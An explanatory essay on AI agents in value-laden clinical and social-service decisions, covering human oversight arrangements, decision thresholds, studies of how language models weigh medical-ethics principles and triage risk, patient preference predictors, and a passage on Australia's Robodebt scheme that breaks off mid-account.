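# Value-laden, high-stakes decisions in clinical and social services: how much autonomy AI agents should have under human oversight

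## What makes a clinical or social decision value-laden, and what part do AI agents now play in it?

A value-laden decision is one whose right answer depends on how someone weighs the possible outcomes, not only on the facts. Doctors and nurses make such decisions about treatment, social workers about families, and benefits officers about who receives money and who must first supply more proof. Many of these decisions are also high-stakes, meaning that a wrong one can do serious harm that is hard to undo. Hospitals and public agencies have begun to use AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over several steps and can act, for example by sending a prescription, as well as advise. Agents can prepare many value-laden decisions and make some of them. The people who run and regulate these services now have to decide how much of the agents' work should take effect without a person's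 approval.

The difficult decisions are both high-stakes and value-laden, but a decision can be one without the other. An error in working out a child's dose of a strong drug from the child's weight is dangerous, but once a doctor has chosen the drug and the dose per kilogram, the rest is arithmetic and everyone wants the same answer. A choice between two equally good clinics is value-laden, since it depends entirely on what the patient prefers, but a bad choice has little consequence.

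### Two decisions

An oncologist can offer a third, more aggressive course of chemotherapy to a patient with advanced cancer whose tumour has kept growing through the first two. Several of the questions this raises are factual, though nobody can answer them with certainty: how likely the tumour is to shrink, how much longer patients in this condition live with the drugs than without them, how often the drugs cause a serious infection, and how many of the remaining days the patient would spend in hospital. Trials and patient records provide evidence on all of these, and a better model could give better estimates.

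Suppose the best estimate is that a treatment would give a patient two extra months, mostly spent ill. One patient accepts it because a grandchild is due in March. Another, with the same scans and estimate, would rather have fewer weeks and spend them at home. Both understand the medicine, and no further test would show that either is wrong.

In the second case, a neighbour telephones the child protection agency to say that two small children are often alone in the evenings and seem hungry, and a social worker must decide whether to investigate the family. Some of the questions are again factual, such as whether the report is accurate and how likely the children are to come to harm in the next few months if nobody visits. Even with answers to these, the agency must choose which of two errors to risk. Doing nothing may leave neglected children without help, while investigating may put a blameless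 family through interviews, questions at the school and an official file, after which the parents may well avoid services they need. Somebody has to decide how many needless investigations are justified to find one child in danger, and that number is not in the records of past cases.

The two cases differ in who has the best claim to weigh the values at stake. In the cancer case it is the patient, so the oncologist should ask the patient. In the neglect case, asking the people affected gives the social worker little guidance, because the children's and parents' interests may conflict, the children may be too young to speak for themselves, and the agency acts for a public that disagrees about how far the state should intervene in family life.

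### Why professionals have discretion

Legislators have mostly left this weighing to professional discretion, the freedom of a trained person to choose among several lawful courses of action, rather than writing it into rules. In England, the Children Act 1989 requires a local authority to make enquiries when it has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable" or "significant". Professional codes also leave room for judgment. In the United States, the National Association of Social Workers' code of ethics sets out values and principles but explicitly does not rank them for cases where they conflict.

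The classic account of discretion in social services is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. Street-level bureaucrats are public employees, such as welfare workers, police officers, teachers and social workers, who deal with citizens face to face and have considerable discretion in how they do it. Lipsky thought this discretion was justified because the situations are too complicated to reduce to a programme and the work requires responding to the particular person.

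Lipsky also saw problems with workers' discretion. Demand for public services always exceeds the staff and money available, so workers invent routines and shortcuts. They ration their time and favour clients who look likely to succeed. Lipsky argued that these habits together become the policy that citizens actually meet, whatever the legislature intended. Software that removes discretion also removes the ability to respond to a case that nobody foresaw. But the fair comparison is with an overloaded worker, some of whose shortcuts are arbitrary.

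### Scores, chatbots and agents

Much of the "AI" in social agencies today scores or flags a case, and a person decides what to do about it. Some states use such tools for SNAP, the US food benefit that reaches roughly 36 million people. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Nevada's software gives each potential error a risk score so that staff can review the most likely mistakes first. Michigan's tool checked 17,500 cases before approval within three months and flagged $150,000 in potential payment errors. Michigan officials stress that an eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision, but they have not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly.

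Even a score has values built into it. Under a new federal law, most states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay part of the benefits, which gives them a strong reason to buy such tools. Yet, as one commentator pointed out to Blake, the main error rate leaves out eligible people whom the state wrongly refused; officials count those cases separately. A state could therefore improve its rate while still refusing food benefits to families that qualify.

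An advisory chatbot produces text for the user to act on, while an agent takes some of those actions itself. *AI agents in clinical practice*, a map of the published evidence, gives an example in which the older kind of tool returns a list of contacts, whereas an agent finds the contacts, phones the clinics and checks the user's calendar for a free slot.

Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, divide an agent's work into planning, action, reflection (checking its own results) and memory. One of their scenarios concerns a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose depends on regular blood tests. The agent compares each new result with the target range, looks for causes such as a missed dose or a new medicine, and alerts staff at once or at the next scheduled review, depending on how far the result is from that range. It may not change the dose without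 human consent. Dinc and Ardic consider the distinction between recommending and executing critical, and they want clinicians to keep the final decisions and interventions. Their scenarios are hypothetical and give no evidence about how the agent performs.

*Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) notes that agents working inside health records may influence decisions even when they place no orders. For example, if an agent prepares the oncologist's summary and omits the patient's remark about wanting to be at home, it has influenced the decision without carrying out any action in the patient's care.

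Agent autonomy is how far an agent's output takes effect without a person's decision. Patient autonomy is a patient's or client's right to decide about their own care and life. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) describes the rise of patient autonomy at the expense of medical paternalism, in the second half of the twentieth century, as probably the most impressive shift in the norms of that relationship. More of one kind of autonomy does not necessarily mean less of the other. An agent that books the appointment a patient asked for, without a clerk, has high agent autonomy and does what the patient wants. An agent that refers every treatment choice to an oncologist has very little agent autonomy, but patient autonomy still suffers if the oncologist approves the aggressive course without asking the patient.

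Two oversight arrangements appear in almost every proposal. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. For example, a nurse signs off every change to a warfarin dose. With a human on the loop, the agent changes doses by itself while someone such as a pharmacist monitors the results and can step in. Researchers have also devised finer scales of autonomy. Ranisch and Salloch think the choice between in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight should depend on the risks and the technology's reliability, and that workflows with no professional involved will not suit many health care settings.

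Cost pressure, however, favours less human involvement. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Agriculture Department, said staffing cuts had made a human in the loop "untenable". Rojas would give agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously, which amounts to a human on the loop. He was discussing the agency's AI tools in general, not decisions on benefit claims. At the same meeting, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop. He compared deploying AI to giving a gun to a child, because the giver is still responsible for the consequences.

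### What agents do in late 2026

In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 81 percent of the 2,203 US hospitals in a national survey used some form of AI in 2025. That figure covers every sort of prediction and text generation, so it is weak evidence of how widely hospitals use agents.

AI agents mostly handle tasks surrounding clinical decisions rather than make the decisions, and many of them answer phones. The billing company Cedar has a voice agent that confirms who is calling, explains bills and handles collections, all tasks with modest stakes. Fierce Healthcare's *Cedar’s voice AI agent has handled nearly 400K patient calls* (2026) reports that, by the company's own count, the agent has taken nearly 400,000 calls since April 2025.

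They are higher at the Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina, which is extending a voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its sites. Triage means sorting patients by urgency. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the pilot cut the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. That figure measures nurses' workload. A fuller assessment would also count the callers with an urgent symptom who waited longer than they would have before.

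Other agents work on the record itself. At Ochsner Health they continuously review primary care providers' patient lists, according to *Agentic AI in Dermatology*, and Duke Health intends to use agents in cardiology to handle scheduling and connect patients with clinical trials. The companies that sell electronic health records are expanding the role of agents the most. *The VIBE-HI framework* reports that in early 2026 Oracle Health added autonomous creation of orders to its clinical agent, and Epic announced a platform on which any member of a health system's staff can set up an agent without writing code. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that by October Epic's agents could also perform tasks in other companies' software, and *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the company was looking into agents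 for such visits. Utah even lets AI systems prescribe, in stages. Record-keeping has not kept pace. In a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders cited in *The VIBE-HI framework*, only 22 percent were confident that they could produce a complete audit trail for their AI within 30 days.

The evidence on AI agents is thinner for social agencies. *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026), a trade report from PYMNTS, describes AI agents in government taking on benefits claims and document validation. Scoring tools like Michigan's and transcription tools that draft social workers' notes are better documented.

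Claimants also use AI. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 possible cases, across 11 jurisdictions, of AI-assisted applications and complaints overwhelming a public service. Some German social courts attribute a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to claims written with AI. Most of the flooding so far has happened because AI has made text easier to produce. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to be able to stop most of it, though the quickest remedies, such as fees, make access less equal. An agency whose intake grows by half in a year will find it hard to have a person handle every case.

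### Advertised autonomy and actual supervision

*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) examines how independent the AI agents that hospitals have already bought are. Between August and December 2025, the largely Stanford-based team held 45- to 60-minute interviews with 20 people in the United States: developers, specialists who fit AI into clinical work, and clinicians who use it. The team used grounded theory, which derives categories from the transcripts instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance, and recruited participants until new interviews stopped producing new categories. The team identified three tensions.

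People in the field do not agree on what "agentic" means. Developers meant planning, memory and tool use, while clinicians tended to mean a fixed workflow that runs automatically. A professor of medicine called the word a buzzword and said people promise that next year's agents will do whatever this year's models cannot. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues think this vagueness causes problems when something goes wrong, because developers can call the product a mere tool while the hospitals that deployed it point to the autonomy in the marketing.

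The team calls its next tension the autonomy contradiction. Vendors advertise systems that reason clinically on their own, but almost every interviewee described systems under constant human supervision. One called them "0% autonomous". A typical success was an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, which cut the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five. The clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. The reasons for this supervision were as much legal and social as technical. The head of a start-up said that society has no framework for letting something that is sometimes wrong operate in a high-stakes environment. Oracle's "autonomous" orders should be checked for whether a clinician still has to sign them, since the word leaves that unclear.

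Companies therefore begin with billing, scheduling and prior authorisation (an insurer's approval before treatment), where they expect little harm. But a refusal or long delay in prior authorisation can keep the cancer patient from the drug as surely as a clinical error can. One interviewee said that such administrative work does not generally affect patient safety, which seems too optimistic for prior authorisation.

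The last tension is that evaluations of agents focus on technical correctness. An earlier review by several of the same researchers found that 83 percent of evaluations looked at technical correctness, 30 percent at human factors and 5 percent at behaviour over time. A high score for unaided diagnosis is a poor guide to how well a system will work if a doctor always supervises it. Such scores also don't reflect the setting. The professor of medicine pointed out that an error rate one could tolerate in primary care, where a follow-up visit allows correction, may be intolerable in an emergency room. Trials in real clinical settings would help, but *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* reviewed more than 200 recent studies and found relatively few systems that had been evaluated in such settings.

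Twenty interviews can show how informed people explain the gap between advertisement and practice, but they cannot measure how wide it is. Most of the interviewees came from academic medical centres, research institutions and technology companies. Few were front-line clinicians, and patients and social services were not represented. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues also write that autonomy in deployment is "decreasing", but interviews from a single five-month period could hardly show a trend.

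Their statement that no fully autonomous system exists in clinical care is also too strong. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a clinician reading the image. IDx-DR is not an agent, however, and the question it answers is about as factual as any in clinical care. The use of agents has also advanced since the interviews, which ended before the Utah prescribing pilots of 2026.

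## Why can better accuracy not settle these decisions?

With a better predictive model, a social worker could estimate more accurately how likely a child is to come to harm. The agency would still have to choose the decision threshold, which is how likely harm must be before somebody visits. In a 1975 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer showed how to calculate this threshold for drugs and operations. The same calculation applies to any choice between acting and holding back.

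### From a probability to a decision

Take the neglect report again, and let p be the probability that the children will come to harm if nobody visits. If they would have come to harm, a visit does some amount of good, B. If they would have been fine, it only harms a blameless family, by an amount C. Staying away counts as zero. The expected value of a visit is then pB − (1 − p)C, and the agency should visit when that is above zero:

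pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(B + C).

We can estimate p from past cases. They can also help us estimate B, which depends partly on how often a visit helps. But they do not show how bad a child's neglect is compared with the ordeal a blameless family goes through, and the threshold depends on that comparison.

Suppose one agency thinks the two errors are equally bad, so B equals C and its threshold is 0.5. Another thinks missing a child in danger is four times as bad as making a needless visit, so its threshold is C/(4C + C), or 0.2. Both use the same model, which gives this family a probability of 0.3. The estimate is perfect in the sense that among 1,000 such families, exactly 300 have children who will come to harm if nobody visits. The first agency visits none of the 1,000, while the second visits them all, helping 300 and troubling 700. Although the agencies agree on all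 these facts, the second counts its visits as a gain of 500 in units of C (300 × 4 − 700), and the first would count the same visits as a loss of 400 (300 − 700).

Better prediction narrows the dispute. These two agencies disagree only about families scored between 0.2 and 0.5. If a model could sort the 1,000 families into 300 certain cases and 700 safe ones, both agencies would visit the first group and leave the second alone. But nobody can expect a model to do that from a telephone call and some official files. In the chemotherapy case, even certainty would not settle the decision, because the patient would still have to say whether the extra months were worth having.

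The formula also assumes that B and C can be measured on one scale. That is fairly natural when a patient weighs months of her own life against her own nausea. In the neglect case, the benefit goes to the children and the cost falls on the parents, so whoever sets the ratio is trading the children's interests against the parents'. Someone who thinks families have a right to be left alone unless there is good cause to intervene may reject that trade whatever the values of B and C.

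### Values in the parts that look technical

Few systems come with a stated value for B or C. The weighing happens anyway, often in design choices that look like engineering.

One such choice is what to predict. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. To find the patients with the greatest need, its developers had trained it to predict the next year's health costs. It predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic conditions than White patients. Obermeyer's team calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of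 those enrolled from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A more accurate forecast of costs would not have fixed this, because the mistake was using cost to measure need.

Accuracy also cannot settle how to order the options. In 2019, the Australian ethicist Rosalind McDougall discussed IBM's Watson for Oncology, which gave doctors a ranked list of cancer treatments, in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. Ranking treatments by length of survival assumes that survival matters most. A patient who would accept a shorter life to spend it at home then sees her preferred option near the bottom of what looks like a purely medical ranking. McDougall feared a return of paternalism, with the computer in place of the doctor, and called for "value-flexible" systems that take in the patient's own priorities before ranking treatments.

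The threshold can also go unstated. ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI released in early 2026, advises people on how urgently to seek care. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it that year and found that it missed more than half of clear emergencies. It advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill within days, to see someone in the next day or two. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative to the natural explanation that the underlying model lacked medical knowledge.

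Several language models answered two questions about the same written cases, in separate sessions. One asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, and the other asked for a recommendation. Comparing the answers shows how heavily each model weighs missed emergencies against wasted trips. A model that sends people to hospital at an estimated risk of 10 percent, for example, is behaving as if a missed emergency were about nine times as bad as a wasted trip. On the main set of 576 cases, the models ranked patients very well, with a 95 to 99 percent chance of giving a true emergency a higher estimate than a non-emergency. This included GPT-5-mini, the small model reportedly behind the OpenAI service. Yet the service caught only 48 percent of emergencies, with about 10 percent false alarms, while the other companies' models caught 94 to 100 percent, with 12 to 28 percent false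 alarms. These results suggest that much of the difference lay in how high the estimated risk had to be before each system recommended emergency care.

The trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms explains much, but not all, of what OpenAI's service missed. Even at the same false-alarm rate, the service caught fewer emergencies than it could have using GPT-5-mini's probabilities, and OpenAI has not disclosed how it set the service up. The main set contains only 64 emergencies, made up of four written cases with 16 variants each. A larger set of 1,248 variants gave broadly similar results.

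On that larger set, Yamin and colleagues also recovered the default cost ratios of 18 model configurations. All put more weight on safety than on saving resources, but by very different amounts, depending on the model and even on how long the same model reasoned. A hospital that upgrades its model may therefore change its threshold without anyone deciding to. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that most of the models it compared with physicians sent patients to more care than they needed, the opposite of the OpenAI service's errors. Superficial changes in how a case was presented often made this worse.

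### Writing the values in

If a system weighs one kind of error against another by a hidden ratio, its owners can choose the ratio openly instead, and a written "five to one" is easier to criticise than a triage nurse's instinct. Yamin and colleagues tried this by telling models that missing an emergency was, say, five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral. GPT-5-mini then caught roughly 50 percent more of the emergencies, with no more false alarms. Across ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, the GPT and DeepSeek models mostly followed the instruction closely when they reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their decisions. Claude models shifted in the right direction, but not as far as asked.

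Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, so the true rate may differ from 20 percent when a model estimates 20 percent. Comparing that estimate directly with C/(B + C) would then put the threshold in the wrong place. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital's clinicians specify the ratio they want and supply a modest sample of reviewed cases, which software can use to find the threshold that best achieves that ratio for the model. This works as long as the relation between estimated and actual risk stays stable.

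So values can be built into a system, at least when two errors and one ratio describe the problem. That leaves the question of who chooses the ratio. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that no single ratio is correct, and that a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different ones.

### Context, reasons and authority

Another common argument against automation is that the record leaves out what matters. In *Human services organizations and the responsible integration of AI*, Perron, Goldkind and colleagues (2025) favour many uses of AI in social work, but they say that AI cannot fully grasp context or understand human experience. They would rule out letting it decide on its own where to place a child, who qualifies for benefits or what a client's diagnosis is.

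*Rethinking Health Agents* (Chung, Xu and Pollack, 2026) gives an invented but clinically checked example. Alex, who is 16 and has kidney disease, must eat very little salt. The clinic's data show his blood pressure, but not that refusing his friends' snacks makes him feel left out, or that the meal plans his parent gets from a chatbot suit neither the family's budget nor its usual food. The diet fails, and nobody at home talks about the lapses.

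But the clinician missed all this too. Alex and his parent agreed to the diet at the appointment and raised no concerns. The example is as much evidence against hurried consultations as against software, and a system that had asked about school lunches would have learned more than the doctor did. Chung and colleagues propose an AI system that helps the family log meals and difficult moments, then shows everyone the same summary, while the clinician keeps the decision. The argument from missing context is an argument about accuracy, and better information can answer much of it. It still holds where people would tell a person something they would not tell a machine, or where a social worker has to visit the home to know what to ask.

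Better data does little to help meet the duty to give reasons. An agency that removes a child or refuses a benefit owes the people affected an account that they can check and dispute. Telling them "the model put you at 0.3" is not enough, even when 0.3 is exactly right. Language models, unlike older scoring tools, can write reasons fluently, but those reasons may have had nothing to do with the decision. A professional may also come up with her stated reasons after deciding, but someone with the power to overrule her can at least question her about them.

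Better accuracy also cannot settle who has the authority to set priorities. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) points out that US homeless services put the most vulnerable households first, while medical triage often favours those who would gain most from treatment. Neither rule follows from the facts about homelessness or illness. Both came out of long social and political processes, and federal policy requires homeless services to take some account of vulnerability. If a software company's training choices set these priorities instead, no one the public can vote out has chosen them.

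One objection to the legitimacy argument is that caseworkers are not elected either, and their shortcuts, as Lipsky saw, also become policy. A legislature or a patients' council can review a weight written into software, but not the habits of 400 caseworkers. A rule that comes out of a political process can also still be a bad one. Most US communities used the VI-SPDAT questionnaire for years to score homeless people, and critics have faulted it for racial bias and poor prediction. The legitimacy argument therefore supports public control of the weights, which seldom exists at present. If that control existed, the argument would be compatible with a good deal of automation.

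Professionals given the same facts disagree with each other, and this is the most difficult objection to all three arguments. *Navigating end-of-life decision-making on ECLS discontinuation in children* reports a survey of clinicians about extracorporeal life support, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. When the machine was not achieving the aims of a child's treatment, half would stop it and other life support and give comfort care, while about a fifth would leave it running without adding anything. Answers differed by region, with 68 percent in Northern Europe choosing to stop and half in Eastern Europe preferring to keep the machine running. Only 15 percent of respondents had a protocol for settling disagreements with the family.

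*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar spread within one country. In each of its 50 dilemmas, 25 US physicians chose between two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or discharging him. In 24 of the 50, neither option won more than 70 percent of the votes, so the decision in such a case depends partly on which physician is on duty.

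Some of that spread is arbitrary and doesn't help patients, but some reflects real disagreement about values. That disagreement is useful because a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can ask for a second opinion, and members of a care team can argue with each other. If every ward used the same model, it would remove the differences in values along with the arbitrary variation.

### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

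A patient in a coma cannot state her values, and some ethicists think a statistical model could predict her wishes better than the people who now speak for her. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old married woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and her parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

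The usual standard in such cases is substituted judgment, which asks a relative or other surrogate to decide as the patient would have decided. Surrogates often misjudge what that would be. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies that asked patients whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in various imagined situations, and separately asked their surrogates to guess the answers. Across 19,526 paired responses from 2,595 patients and their surrogates, the surrogates were right 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Among studies that asked about dementia and other loss of mental capacity, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found a median agreement of 71 percent, with results from 33 to 100 percent. In one of those studies, with 50 pairs, surrogates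 who had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand were markedly more accurate.

A patient preference predictor would estimate the answer from data. In the original proposal, the data were surveys of what people of similar age, sex and background say they want. The personalised version would train a language model on the patient's own writings and past medical choices, which answers the objection that S is more than an average woman of 26. A prediction might also spare relatives some distress. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* emphasises how stressful it is to guess, with limited information, when a loved one's life depends on the answer.

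In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates supported using predictors, though with conditions. The other five would not use one because they had decided by the patient's best interests, not by what the patient would have chosen. Many held that the surrogate, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities. Twenty-six interviews from four hospitals are too few to show how common these views are, but the fear about denying care is reasonable, since whoever pays for a predictor may also pay for the patient's care.

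Accuracy is also hard to measure. Every accuracy figure above compares a guess with what a healthy, or at least competent, person said about an imagined future. Nobody can ask S now, and a predictor would have to be tested the same way, so it could forecast her questionnaire answers better than her husband without anyone learning whether it had forecast her wishes. Philosophers also object that correctly forecasting a choice is not the same as making it. If S's autonomy matters because the decision should be hers, relying on a machine's very good guess respects it only indirectly, though the same is true of relying on her parents' guess.

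Accuracy still helps most in predicting a patient's preferences, because this turns a question about values into a question of fact about one person. But someone must first decide that the patient's earlier preferences should govern, and the five dissenting surrogates did not accept that.

### Values language models apply to clinical dilemmas

Language models already give recommendations in cases like these, so researchers have begun to measure which values the recommendations favour. Most of these researchers use the four principles of medical ethics: patient autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fair shares for others). The framework deliberately leaves the principles unranked, but Mugu, Carr and colleagues say in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (2025) that in practice autonomy often comes first when the principles conflict.

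Chandak and colleagues gave 12 leading models each of their 50 dilemmas ten times. Eleven of the models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. The models' answers did not vary more on dilemmas that split physicians; the average correlation between model variation and physician disagreement was almost exactly zero. In their written explanations, the models usually mentioned the values on both sides before reaching the same conclusion again. A patient reading one of these explanations would get a fair account of the disagreement but would not learn that a second doctor might well have advised the opposite.

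The team then estimated from these choices how much weight each model and physician gave to each principle. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range of the individual physicians. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6 and 13 percent of the weight, compared with 44 percent for the physicians as a group. These percentages are uncertain because they depend on judgments about which values each option served. When other physicians relabelled the options, the full ranking of the four principles stayed the same for only two of the 12 models, though the order of the models by distance from the physicians mostly held. The 25 physicians were unpaid volunteers, mainly from academic hospitals.

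The experiment also bears on McDougall's demand for value-flexibility. Rewording a case changed the recommendation less than 9 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for asking again with the same wording. Reversing the values in the case, for instance by having a patient refuse treatment they had previously wanted, changed it 23 percent of the time, so the three models tested this way were sensitive to values and not just to wording. But the recommendation stayed the same in about three out of four reversals. Other considerations may rightly have decided some of those cases, but for a tool meant to follow the patient, that would need to be shown.

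*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) found more uniform results across 11 models and 208 dilemmas about rare diseases, where a single treatment can cost over two million dollars. Every model chose the option labelled justice more often than any other, in 57 to 70 percent of the cases that offered it. These choices mostly favoured distributing resources equally, with much less weight on who was sickest. That tends to mean a child with a rare and fatal disease is refused treatment. *PrinciplismQA* (2025) likewise found models strongest on autonomy and justice and weakest on beneficence, which improved with fine-tuning on medical material.

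Zhao and colleagues also report that the choices depended heavily on who the case named as the decision-maker. In the GPT models, the odds of choosing the autonomy option were 5.7 times as high when that was an individual as when it was a committee. The researchers interpret this as deference to authority.

In these cases, though, nearly all the justice dilemmas involved a committee (324 of 357 responses), so an autonomy option put to a committee was probably competing with justice, which the models tended to choose anyway. Competition from justice may explain part of the shift. GPT-4.1 wrote the cases, and no physicians answered them for comparison.

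### Kidneys and housing

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) compares how 12 models and the people in an earlier study allocated one kidney between two patients, one of whom had drunk heavily. Seven of the models were tested both with and without extended reasoning. Models and people gave almost identical ratings of the drinker's responsibility for drinking (4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale), but they allocated the kidney differently. About 68 percent of the people gave it to the other patient, while models did so 9 percent of the time with extended reasoning and 25 percent without it. In nearly all other cases the models chose at random, and they rated it unfair to decide by past behaviour.

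Scoring this as an error would be a mistake, because ethicists disagree about whether behaviour should count, and many doctors would reach the same decision as the models. The practical danger, according to Hosseini and colleagues, is that a clinician who sees that the model's output matches her judgment about responsibility will assume that it also matches her judgment about who should get the kidney.

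The preference for a lottery is also fragile. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, tested nine somewhat older models on kidney cases in which the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. Those models rarely chose to toss a coin when given the option. They also went against the majority choice in at most about 6 percent of answers, compared with 17 percent for people. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own study to the cases, since their patients were identical except for the one feature on which the models declined to act. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions brought Dickerson's models closer to human choices and made them express more indecision, though still not in the cases where people hesitated.

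For social services, the best evidence comes from St. Louis, where Pokharel and colleagues had the real assessments of 1,584 homeless single adults, families and young people. They first asked eight models, some of them large commercial ones, to choose which household in each of ten published pairs should get transitional housing, which is scarce and comes with support, and which should get a shelter bed. When given only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight models favoured the household at lower risk. Helping the people most likely to succeed is a defensible policy, but it is the opposite of the official one.

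The team could not send confidential files to a commercial service, so for the full ranking they ran two small models, of seven and eight billion parameters, on their own machines. The models compared pairs of households, and an algorithm turned the results into a list. Two runs on the same households should give nearly the same list. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the Llama model's two lists agreed at 0.13 to 0.25 and the DeepSeek model's at 0.03 to 0.48. Agreement with the official vulnerability scores was close to zero, between −0.20 and 0.22. The models' rankings also did not reflect caseworkers' knowledge that the scores lacked. For single adults, the official score predicted who received intensive help better than either model did, and for families and young people, neither the score nor the models predicted it well.

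These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the results are little evidence of what the best models would do. The results still matter because social agencies have the same confidentiality problem. Perron and colleagues recommend small local models to these agencies for that reason. They use an eight-billion-parameter Llama model themselves, though to sort case notes rather than to rank people.

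Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues followed up in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) by looking for contradictions within a single run. If a model puts household A before B, B before C, and C before A, no ranking can respect all three judgments. Their measure is 1 minus the number of such cycles divided by the largest number possible, so a perfectly consistent model scores 1 and one that chooses at random scores about 0. They tested three small models on the housing data and on emergency-department records. Llama contradicted itself least on every dataset, but Qwen was always the most stable from one run to the next, even though it contradicted itself most on three of the four datasets. An agency that checked only one of these properties could easily pick the wrong model.

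Collecting more comparisons made the final lists more stable but did not make circles, in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A, less common. If a household is in a circle, its place in the queue depends on how the ranking algorithm happens to break that circle. If the family asks why another went first, the caseworker has no true answer.

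## What happened when social agencies let software decide?

The St. Louis experiments used old files, so nobody's place in the housing queue depended on them. Agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and Arkansas applied software to live cases and did serious harm. Amsterdam tried something similar with far more care, and gave up. These systems were all formulas and risk scores, not AI agents. In each case the fault could lie in the automation, in the policy it carried out, or in the lack of a working appeal, and better software would fix only the first.

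### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Software compared the earnings people had declared with those their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had named, often a whole tax year, and calculated a debt from the result.

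Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then has no work and claims benefit for the second half. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. She earns nothing while claiming, so she is entitled to the full A$600 in each of those 13 fortnights and owes nothing. But the software averages her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives her an income of A$1,000 in each. At that income the benefit would be only A$200, because 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = 400 is deducted. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total, and a 10 percent penalty brings the demand to A$5,720.

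The law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income, so that people would get help when they had no work. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. An expert who reported to the later Royal Commission pointed out in The Conversation that it works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Robodebt removed the human investigation. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, describes the change in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Compliance officers had previously examined about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain an overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, made the employer supply details. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the figure, for work up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told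 people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people online. By late 2016, the department was sending 20,000 letters a week.

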